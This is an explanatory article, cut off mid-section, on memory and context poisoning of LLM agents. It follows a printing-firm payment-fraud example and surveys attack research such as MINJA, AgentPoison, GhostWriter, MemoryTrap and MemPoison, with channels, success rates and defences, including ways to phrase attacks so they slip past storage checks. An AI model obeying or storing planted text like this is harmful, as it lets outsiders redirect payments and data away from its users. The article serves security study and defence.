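# Memory and context poisoning in LLM agents: limiting what poisoned text can influence

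## What an AI agent reads before it acts

Memory and context poisoning are attacks on AI agents through the text they read. An agent is a language model that works toward a task by calling tools, such as email, search or payment functions. Its context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. Its persistent memory is the text or records that the software keeps after a session ends and brings back in later ones. Context poisoning means getting false or hostile text into the context by any route. Memory poisoning means getting such text stored, so that it also affects later sessions. An attacker can carry out either attack by writing something the agent will read, without breaking into the model, the tools or the user's account.

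Suppose a small printing firm uses an AI agent with access to the office mailbox, the invoice records and the bank. An email arrives, apparently from the firm's paper supplier, saying that the supplier's bank account has changed. Someone has asked the agent to go through the morning's email, and while doing so it stores the new account number as a fact about the supplier. Six weeks later, when nobody has that email open, the owner makes a legitimate request to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The software retrieves the stored account number and adds it to the model's input along with the request. The model proposes a transfer to that account, which belongs to a fraudster.

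### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around the model does the acting. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that work on a user's behalf by repeatedly calling tools in a loop. One pass goes roughly like this:

1. A request arrives.
2. Software assembles the context from the system instructions, the user's messages, any retrieved memory, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls.
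3. The model produces either a final answer or a proposal to call a particular tool with particular arguments.
4. If the output is a tool call, software runs it.
5. Software adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

Paying the supplier might take three passes. The model first proposes looking up the invoice. It proposes a transfer once the amount is in its context. After the bank's confirmation arrives, it writes a reply to the owner and the loop stops.

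OpenAI's coding agent Codex is an example of the second step in a real product. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (Vaughan, 2026), the prompt begins with a system message of general rules, followed by tool descriptions and then developer instructions, some of which come from files named AGENTS.md. The full conversation history, including tool results, comes last. The model's reasoning also goes back into the prompt (InfoQ, 2026), so a wrong conclusion from an early pass is still in the prompt on later passes.

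This context grows as the agent works. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each new message goes to the model together with the messages and tool calls from previous turns. The context window limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can handle in one call, and OpenAI notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in one turn could exhaust it. Software can make room by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary written by a model. Until something removes it, a web page that the agent opened at the start of a task stays in the context, and the model reads it again before each later proposal. The owner's instruction to pay an invoice may be a dozen words in a context of many thousands, most of which the owner neither wrote nor saw.

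### One stream of tokens

All of this material reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Chat software adds role tags that label each passage as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The tags are meant to establish a ranking, in which system instructions override user messages and tool output informs the model without commanding it. But the tags are also tokens in that sequence, and a model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to.

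Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same in every case, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. The classifier identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The writing style had far more effect than the tags. This was also true of text that sounded like a user but sat inside a tool tag, as an instruction hidden in an email would. In one model, the classifier gave such text an 88%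 probability of being user text and 9% of being tool text.

Ye and colleagues also linked this internal measurement to behaviour. The more strongly a planted command registered as user text, the more often agents obeyed it. Newer models may well follow their labels more reliably than the ones in that study. Even with better training, though, the label would only guide the model, because no separate mechanism would force it to comply.

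Older technologies had a similar flaw, and engineers removed it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A new signalling standard in the 1980s ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A database engine can prevent this because it handles commands and data differently, so it can treat a value as data whatever the value contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind, because a language model only predicts the next token from the text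 so far and has no second channel for commands.

It is also doubtful that anyone would want a model that ignored every instruction outside the user's message. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation, which is also outside text. In their example, an agent summarising an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which would probably please the user. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text that prompted the change came from and how much it changed the task, neither of which can be determined from the wording alone.

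### What agents keep between sessions

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, describes language models as stateless. Each inference is independent of the last, so a model by itself carries nothing from one session to the next. When an assistant seems to remember a customer, software has usually saved some text and pasted it back into the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides what agents keep into factual memory (statements about the user or the world), experience memory (past actions and how they turned out) and procedural memory (reusable steps for a task). Products package these in various ways, and the supplier's email could end up in any of them.

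| Form of memory | How it usually comes back | What the March email could turn into |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | Software searches for entries similar to the request | A one-line entry giving the supplier's new account |
| Notes, often with links between them | Software searches, then may follow links to related notes | A note on the supplier, linked to its invoices |
| Summaries of long sessions | The summary stands in for the earlier text | A sentence in a digest of the week's correspondence |
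| Records of past successes, and skills built from them | Software loads them when a similar task comes up | A worked example of paying this supplier |
| Instruction files | Software loads them at every start | A standing rule about supplier payments |

The forms differ in how much they can affect the agent. A stored fact has an effect only if it matches a request, but an instruction file can have one without a match. Dash and colleagues identify procedural memory as a higher-impact target because it directly controls what the agent executes, while the other kinds of memory only inform its reasoning.

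*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an article from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a vulnerability in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that let stored text reach the system prompt, the highest-ranked part of the context. A developer only had to copy a code repository and approve the agent's suggestion to install some missing packages for hostile text to enter the agent's persistent memory and global configuration. From the memory, the text entered the system prompt. The effect carried over to other projects and survived reboots. After researchers at Cisco reported the problem, Claude Code stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. This closed that route, but memories that enter the context under a lower-ranked label are still in the same stream of tokens.

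Agent memory also differs from the document collections, such as an index of policy documents, that companies have connected to chatbots for some years. Those collections change when a curator edits them, but an agent writes to its own memory during normal work. According to *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such memories, the central difficulty is that an attacker can insert text through the same path the agent uses to accumulate useful experience. Closing that path would protect the printing firm's assistant, but it would also prevent the assistant from remembering customers from one day to the next.

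### Write, retrieve, act

A compact notation for the cycle comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoning across many sessions. Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $M_t$ stand for the contents of memory after session $t$. Memory starts empty. At the end of each session the software writes:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \text{session}_t)$$

Here $U$ covers everything a memory system might do when it updates, including extracting facts, merging entries and adding links. The session record includes the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer. At the start of a session the software reads:

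$$c_t = \text{retrieve}(M_{t-1}, \text{request}_t)$$

The agent loop starts with the request and the retrieved text $c_t$ in its context. In a common design, which *SMSR* describes, software finds this text by converting the request into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), comparing it with the vectors of the stored entries, and returning the $k$ entries whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

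Suppose the printing firm's assistant reads the email in session 12. The email is a tool result, so it belongs to the session record, and $U$ receives it along with everything the owner typed that morning. If $U$ extracts the account number, $M_{12}$ contains it. Sessions 13 to 39 deal with print jobs and holiday rotas, so retrieval does not return the entry, and it lies dormant in the store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the same dormancy for its own attack, which lasts until a user sends a request that closely resembles the one the attacker had in mind. In session 40 the owner asks for the supplier to be paid. Retrieval searches $M_{39}$ and returns the entry in $c_{40}$.

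The email plays no part in session 40, and the fraudster need not do anything that day. Unless the software recorded an origin (the channel through which the text arrived) when it stored the entry, $c_{40}$ gives the model an account number with no sign that a stranger supplied it. The next memory write draws on this session, so $M_{40}$ may also hold a record that the firm paid the supplier at this account, which would give the false number a payment history.

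The equations put all writing to memory at the end of a session. Dash and colleagues describe real agents that also write to memory partway through a task, for instance when they read text that contains an instruction to do so.

### Memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, the older of the two ideas, an attacker tries to change what an agent does by planting text in material it reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave an early description of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, most researchers studying prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in web pages and emails, and showed that these could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4.

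The same paper contains an early case of memory poisoning. The researchers gave a GPT-4 chat application a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the attack there. After they reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the attack resumed. The payload was harmless (it made the application talk like a pirate), but the attack had persisted through the reset because part of it was saved in memory.

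An ordinary injection must be in the context each time it works, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues put it, and can take effect later. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses the name sleeper memory poisoning for attacks in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store an invented memory about its user, which can then resurface in several later conversations. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the planted item may come into play weeks afterwards, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. This delay makes detection difficult because neither session looks suspicious on its own. A reviewer would see an assistant reading a post and taking a note in session 12, and an owner paying a regular supplier in session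 40.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, because an injection can cause the assistant to write poisoned text to memory. But the supplier's email could also poison memory without containing any instructions. A false statement is enough if the software selects it for storage, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect it.

Researchers also disagree about when an attack has succeeded. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the target text, or a paraphrase of it, is in the store. Yang and colleagues count the later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. The fraudster's attack therefore succeeds in March by the first definition, but not until the transfer by the second. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

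The standard name for this family of attacks is Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06), the sixth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks that OWASP (2025) drew up with more than 100 contributors. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, describes attackers who insert forged or misleading content into an agent's short-term context or long-term stores. The agent then treats that content as true in later tasks. The category is wider than memory poisoning because it includes short-term context. Its boundary with the first entry on the list, Agent Goal Hijack, is not sharp. That entry covers an email that diverts the agent's current task. OWASP treats the poisoning of training data as a separate risk, since poisoning an agent's memory does not change the model it runs on.

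### Influence and authority

After reading all this, the model produces a proposal, which is an action or answer put forward before anything has decided whether it may take effect. In the supplier case, the proposal is a short piece of text that names the payment tool, an amount and an account. No money moves until software runs it. The fraudster's email influenced the proposal by supplying the account number. But authority, the entitlement to make the payment happen, belongs to the firm's owner. The owner is a principal, a person or organisation entitled to instruct the agent.

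Many agents run every call the model proposes, so anyone who can influence those proposals can spend the firm's money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. One reason, from Christodorescu and colleagues, is that a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures.

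The printing firm could prevent the fraud in two ways. It could keep the March entry from reaching the model when a payment is due. Or the payment software could check each proposed account against a supplier register that no email can alter, and refuse the transfer if the account is not listed, whatever the model has read. This check protects the money even if the false number stays in memory, provided that people do not overrule it on the assistant's word. Sotiropoulos also gives an example of people relying on the assistant's word, in which an assistant reports, based on a poisoned memory entry, that a supplier payment has met all policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

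## How untrusted text gets into an agent's memory

The supplier's email could redirect a payment six weeks later only because the printing firm's assistant had stored part of it. An outsider usually cannot edit an agent's memory directly, so they have to get the agent to do it. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, and nine weaknesses that let outsiders exploit them. They assume an attacker who can only put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. This attacker cannot read or change the memory, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the model's reasoning.

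### Four channels for writing

The simplest method is to write text that tells the agent to remember something. An email telling the agent to remember a new account number can trigger the same memory write as a request from the user, because the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. The attacker only needs to know that the agent responds to instructions in ordinary language. In one variant, the planted text tells the agent to store something as soon as the user says "yes" or "ok". When the user agrees to an ordinary question from the agent, the agent stores the planted information as if the user had approved it.

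An agent may also have a standing policy in its system prompt, such as an instruction to save anything relevant or important. Dash and colleagues found wording of this kind in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The model selects what to save by comparing what it reads with the policy, so an attacker has to write something that seems worth keeping but does not need to know the policy's exact wording. The supplier's email needs no instruction to save the new bank details, because a bookkeeping assistant should remember a change of account. An attacker can also invent the log of a successful task, with one step that fetches a configuration file from the attacker's server. If the agent reads a file containing this log, it may store the whole log as a method that works.

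Compaction can also carry untrusted text into long-term memory if the software stores the summary there. It may run when a session ends as well as when the context fills up. The prompts for this step typically do not tell the model to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently, and the model often cannot identify which source a passage came from. An attacker can make a claim more likely to appear in the summary by repeating it in different words, since the summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context. To do this, the attacker needs to know roughly what the agent's context limit is, which an outsider can infer.

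Finally, some agents write skills, which are reusable procedures based on what the agent did to finish an unfamiliar task or recover from an error. If planted text added a step to the task, that step goes into the procedure too, and nothing inspects the procedure before the agent saves it. The attacker has to know that the agent creates skills this way, but doesn't need to know how the process works. HERMES, an agent from the developer Nous Research, also revises its skills as it uses them, and it treats any step that ran without an error as validated. If a planted step runs without an error, more of the later steps can come to depend on its output with each revision.

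Every channel except skill creation has two weaknesses: text from all sources shares one context, and nothing checks what the model decides to store before it is stored. Skill creation also lacks an inspection, but a different one.

### How often planted text is stored and used

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often attacks through these channels succeed. It has 3,240 test cases in settings such as email, calendars and web browsing. In each case, the agent gets an ordinary task whose material contains planted text. After the session, a separate judge model checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the stored content affects what the agent does.

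Averaged over OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, the content reached memory in 50.46% of cases (the attack success rate), and 41.05% of those stored entries went on to affect the agent (the retrieval success rate). The two agents differed greatly, however.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored entries that had an effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored entries that had an effect |
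|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Instruction that waits for a "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Planted step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

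Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of attacks that ran to completion. Averaged across the rows, this share is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily HERMES writes to and reads from memory. It has a broad policy on what to keep, and its compaction threshold is just 2,200 characters. At the start of each session, it copies its stored memory into the system prompt, so a poisoned entry is in the context even when it is unrelated to the request. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

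They conclude that the design choices that help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison. An assistant that saves more can recall more of what its customers want, and one that loads its memory automatically does not rely on the model to look it up. This is a reasonable account, but MPBench measures only the risk, not how well either agent does its ordinary work. Comparing two agents also cannot separate the effect of their memory designs from that of their other differences. The email, Slack and web cases are simplified too, because the planted text arrived alongside the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted data. In a working product, it would arrive through a tool call. MPBench follows each entry into one later session, whereas Yang and colleagues track effects that build up over many.

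### From access to the store to an ordinary email

The attacker in MPBench has little access, whereas earlier research began with attackers who could add text to the store themselves. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested such an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents to help a model answer a question. For each targeted question, the researchers added five malicious texts to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from the NQ dataset. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model reads only the few texts that retrieval returns, and the attacker's texts had to outrank the others for only one question.

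*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents that look up past cases before they act. The attacker can insert a few records into the store, but also needs a trigger phrase to appear in the user's request. The software compares requests and records as vectors, so the researchers searched for a trigger that moves any request containing it away from ordinary requests and close to the planted records. Requests without the trigger still retrieve ordinary records, so the agent seems to work normally. Across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, retrieval returned the planted records in 82% of attempts and the attack achieved its final aim in 63%, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Write access is a realistic assumption when an agent relies on a source that anyone can edit, and Chen and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example.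 The attack is a poor fit for the printing firm, where the fraudster can neither edit the memory nor choose the owner's words.

When an agent's users share one memory, an attacker who is one of those users can poison it without write access. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, called MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Suppose a hospital agent stores each question together with the reasoning that answered it, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a remark claiming that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent reasons accordingly, and the software stores the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the remark. Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier answers and imitates them, until the memory holds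 normal-looking questions about A with answers about B. When a doctor later asks about A, these records are among the closest matches.

In tests on three agents, the false reasoning appeared in 98.2% of the answers to the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the answers to the victims' questions. The memories in these tests started empty or with four records, which helped the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records but stayed above 80% on a second medical set and a shopping site. Giving each user a separate memory would stop this attack, unless the attacker could get into the victim's account.

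The attack in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) requires only a document that the agent will read, such as a software project's README file. It targets DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that consults records of its past successes. The document contains code that builds a store of 110 such records, of which 100 are harmless and 10 recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, under the label "validated" or "safe". Twelve ordinary requests then retrieved 48 records, and 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. The agent combines the results of a search by shared words and a search by meaning, so a poisoned record needs to rank well in only one of the searches.

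That is a large share for 9% of the store, but the attack works only if the agent runs code it finds in a document. An attacker who can make it do that has more direct ways to cause harm. Srivastava and He also measured only which records the agent retrieved, not whether it followed the advice in them.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes GhostWriter, an attack that requires no account or code. The attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation. In one scenario, the email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the user's message for that colleague to the attacker. The attacker never sees the victim's memory, but can use a public archive of business email to predict likely kinds of request and word the email or invitation to match. The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models. On average, the planted content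 reached memory in about 98% of attempts and changed what the agent did in about 60%.

The 98% is far higher than the 8.33% that Dash and colleagues measured for plausible false facts on OpenClaw. Much of the difference probably comes from how the agents decide what to write. Memory systems like those in the GhostWriter tests tend to keep every interaction in some form, while OpenClaw lets the model judge what is worth saving. Mem0 and ExpeL, the only two systems in those tests that stored less than 100% of the attacks, rewrite content before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's part.

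### Harmful memories from true records

An agent can also form a harmful memory even when every record it learns from is true. Suppose the printing firm's owner has accepted three changes of bank details without the usual phone call, each time because the supplier had come to the office in person. If the assistant remembers that such changes need no phone call but not why, it will apply that rule to the fraudster's email too.

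*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of failure with 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. Some poisoned versions contain false content or fabricated evidence. Others use only authentic records, with a change to either the context that shows where a lesson applies, the choice of which records to keep, or the order in which the agent merges them into memory.

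The evaluation covered six models from 2026 and counted only questions that a model answered properly both with no memory and with clean memory. On multiple-choice questions, averaged over all the manipulations, the rate of harmful answers with poisoned memory ranged from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model had its own set of qualifying questions, so these rates can't be used to rank the models by safety.

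The selection of records had an especially large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to the proper behaviour on 96.2% of questions when it formed its memory from all the available records, but on 28.8% when it used a subset that the researchers had chosen to mislead it. Part of this gap may come from the larger amount of evidence in the full set. The amount of evidence cannot explain the effect of order, because the records stay the same. The model kept to the proper behaviour on 77.5% of questions when the records were in random order and on 42.1% when they were in the harmful order.

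Such records contain little that a filter can detect. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a keyword filter left the average attack success rate at 58.8%, and a model acting as judge lowered it only to 57.5%. A-MemGuard, the best of the five defences, lowered it to 50.6%, mostly by countering the effect of order.

Pan and colleagues chose the records and their order themselves. An outsider would have to influence both in a working agent, perhaps by sending it many messages of one kind, and MemForm does not measure how hard that would be. The results still show that checking that each record is true is not enough to make the resulting memory safe.

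### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco's researchers found a vulnerability in Claude Code, which they named MemoryTrap, that let a malicious JavaScript package alter the agent's memory. JavaScript packages can run a script during installation, a risk that developers have known about for years. According to Cisco, once the user approved an installation that Claude Code had offered to carry out, such a script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The version the researchers examined loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. The script also changed a global setting so that text chosen by the attacker entered the context before every prompt. If the user had turned automatic memory off, another change turned it back on at each launch.

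The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and the agent complied on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep an API key, which works like a password for an online service. The agent recommended writing the key directly into the project's source code and gave no warning.

In this attack, the script wrote to the memory files itself, without the model deciding to store anything. It therefore bypassed all four channels that Dash and colleagues describe, and a check on the agent's own memory writes would not have caught it. OWASP's article on the case calls Anthropic's change in version 2.1.50 the right fix for the path that Cisco found. The change keeps memory files out of the system prompt, but a script running with the user's permissions can still modify them.

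Anthropic told Cisco that this is intentional. It fully trusts the machine's user and any script that runs as that user, and it holds users responsible for vetting the software they install. Other desktop software follows much the same rule, but the rule is harder on users when the agent itself suggested the installation. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies should manage agent memory as strictly as passwords and system configuration, which would include tracking where entries came from, setting expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation.

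### Checks before storage

When the agent writes its own memory, software can inspect each candidate entry before saving it, for example with a scanner built to detect prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such scanners on memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to check whether a text contains an injection. It caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of attacks with visible commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

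The gap was even wider in the GhostWriter tests. PromptArmor, this time using a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that, like the supplier's email, politely stated something false.

Telling the judging model what to look for helps only against the attack the designer has in mind. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any question suggesting that one patient's data was under another's name. It caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on one set of medical records but none of 135 on a shopping site. When asked to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 53 of the 135 on the shopping site but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about the medical records.

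*When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a more structured check called AM-Sentry, in which a model scores each candidate and fixed rules decide whether to store it. The mildest setting asks only whether the information could be useful later. The middle setting uses four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, origin $o$ (higher for the user and colleagues, lower for strangers) and type $t$ (1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information, 0 for a fact). The rules combine them into a value score and a risk score:

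$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad\qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

The software stores the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. If the judge classes the supplier's new account number as contact information, $V$ is only 0.1, even with an origin score of 0. If the judge also rates the number as essential for future payments, $U$ is at least 0.6, even with a reliability score of 0. The software would then store the number, because the formula rates instructions as dangerous and facts as nearly harmless.

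The strictest setting addresses the problem more directly, using a seven-item checklist that includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A bad score on the behaviour item is enough to reject the entry. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model.

The researchers tested these settings on the polite emails, which were the hardest to detect. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the middle setting still let 70–84% of them into memory, depending on the memory system. The strictest setting reduced the average to 15% with three of the four models, but 77% still got in with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check on memory entries as they are retrieved reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

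The agents lost little usefulness. The researchers had them work through a simulated office week, then asked them about facts and set them tasks, some of which depended on details that had changed during the week. With the memory system A-Mem, the similarity between the agents' answers and the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale for most models under the stricter settings. The agents chose the correct tool about as often as before. However, the researchers picked the weights in the formulas by intuition and did not test attackers who knew the rules. An attacker who knew the middle setting's formula could phrase the attack as a fact.

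Srivastava and He suggest a different check, in which the agent signs the record of each task it completes successfully and the software ignores records without a valid signature. This would exclude records inserted by an outside script. It would not help much against the supplier's email, because the assistant itself would create the record and could sign it.

Most of these checks also judge one entry at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which no single entry reveals the harm. In the printing firm's case, one note might say that the supplier now has two bank accounts, another that payments to the newer one clear faster, and a third that account's number. Each is plausible, and the harm appears only when the assistant reads them together. The paper also tested entries that stay harmless until a certain situation arises, such as an instruction that applies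 only to the month-end report. The table gives the share of the paper's 1,227 cases in which poisoned memory led the agent to the attacker's answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Harm split across entries | Harm after a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Model judge before storage | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
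| Several defences combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check cut the success rate of single-entry attacks by about 90%, but it cut split attacks by only 56% and triggered attacks by 64%. Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before storage have a structural blind spot for both split and triggered attacks. Their figures support this better for split attacks, since the model judge reduced triggered attacks by 75%, slightly more than the 73% it achieved on single entries. This is probably because an instruction to copy the month-end report to an outside address looks suspicious even before the trigger occurs. An entry from a split attack, such as a note that a supplier has two accounts, contains nothing suspicious.

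To confirm that split attacks depend on the combination, Gao and colleagues removed entries from what the model had retrieved and ran the request again. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the response after removing entry $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change after removing both $i$ and $j$. They define the interaction between the two entries as:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

$\Omega_{ij}$ is positive when the attack needs both entries, because removing either one defeats it and removing the other as well has no further effect. It is zero when the entries work independently, because their effects add. For split attacks, $\Omega_{ij}$ averaged 0.176, and removing all the planted entries turned 88.9% of the poisoned answers back into clean ones.

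Split attacks succeed only if retrieval returns all the pieces at once. With defences active before storage, 38.59% of these attacks got every piece into memory but failed because retrieval missed some of them. When retrieval returned every piece, the agent gave the attacker's intended answer in 83.6% of cases.

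## How stored text comes back and steers what the agent proposes

By the time the printing firm's owner asks the agent to pay the supplier, the false account number may be one of hundreds of stored entries. It does harm only if the software puts it back into the context and the model then acts on it. Researchers have measured these two steps separately, and a memory system that does well on one can do badly on the other.

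### How retrieval chooses

Most memory systems rank entries by similarity, scoring each one by the cosine of the angle between the request's vector $q$ and the entry's vector $m$:

$$\text{sim}(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Without a minimum score, the software returns the $k$ highest-scoring entries even when none is relevant. Some systems also search for shared words or names. In another design, a second language model reads the stored entries and picks the ones that seem useful for the request.

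Other systems, like HERMES, load some stored text without searching for it. The memory system Letta loads its "core" blocks in every session, and *Hidden in Memory* describes ChatGPT as placing all of a user's stored memories in the context.

Poisoned text can also come back through links between entries. The A-MEM system stores each session as a note and returns some of the notes linked to the ones that match. The Memora system stores short facts with links to the sessions they came from. Yang and colleagues traced a Memora run in which the search returned 12 facts and the links from them added seven whole sessions. The poisoned session was not among the search results and came in through a link from a harmless fact. At the printing firm, a correct note about the supplier's delivery days could bring back the whole March session in the same way.

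Retrieval can also omit poisoned text. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, the stored session contained the planted text word for word, but the returned facts did not include it.

### Why a close match can be false

The similarity formula ignores who wrote an entry and whether it is true. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how much this matters on a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in much the same words as the question. For example, if the user had 20 Spotify playlists, the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The exchanges contained no instructions, and nobody used the search system to tune them.

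These 360 exchanges made up about 1.2% of the store, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A false exchange ranked first for every question because its wording gave it a similarity score 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence's. False exchanges filled 20% of the 15 retrieved places, as expected if all three came back each time.

The genuine evidence probably ranked below the poisoned text in retrieval because people tend to mention facts in passing. An old invoice might give the supplier's real account number among paper weights and delivery dates. A note that says only "account for paying the supplier's invoices", followed by a number, matches a request to pay the supplier more closely than the invoice does.

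The attacker in this test knew the questions beforehand, which was a considerable advantage. Karunanidhi also works for the company that makes the tested memory system, although the results are unflattering to it.

### MemoryDojo's measurements

For the MemoryDojo benchmark, Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks, called trajectories, in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of these, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations. Each task runs in a separate session with a fresh context, and only the memory and the state of the applications carry over.

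In each run, the researchers add planted text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then leave the agent to its ordinary tasks. The text aims at a fixed outcome, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account or a recommendation of a particular hotel. They ran the agent with five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Their main measures are:

- **Insertion rate:** the share of runs in which the memory contains the planted text, or a recognisable version or fragment of it, after the poisoned session.
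- **Retrieval rate:** the share of all later sessions in which at least one retrieved item contains it.
- **Later-task reach:** the share of all later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim.

The last two are related by a simple product. Let $N$ be the number of later sessions across all runs, $R$ the number in which the software retrieved poison, and $S$ the number in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim. If the agent does so only in sessions where it has retrieved poison, then:

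$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

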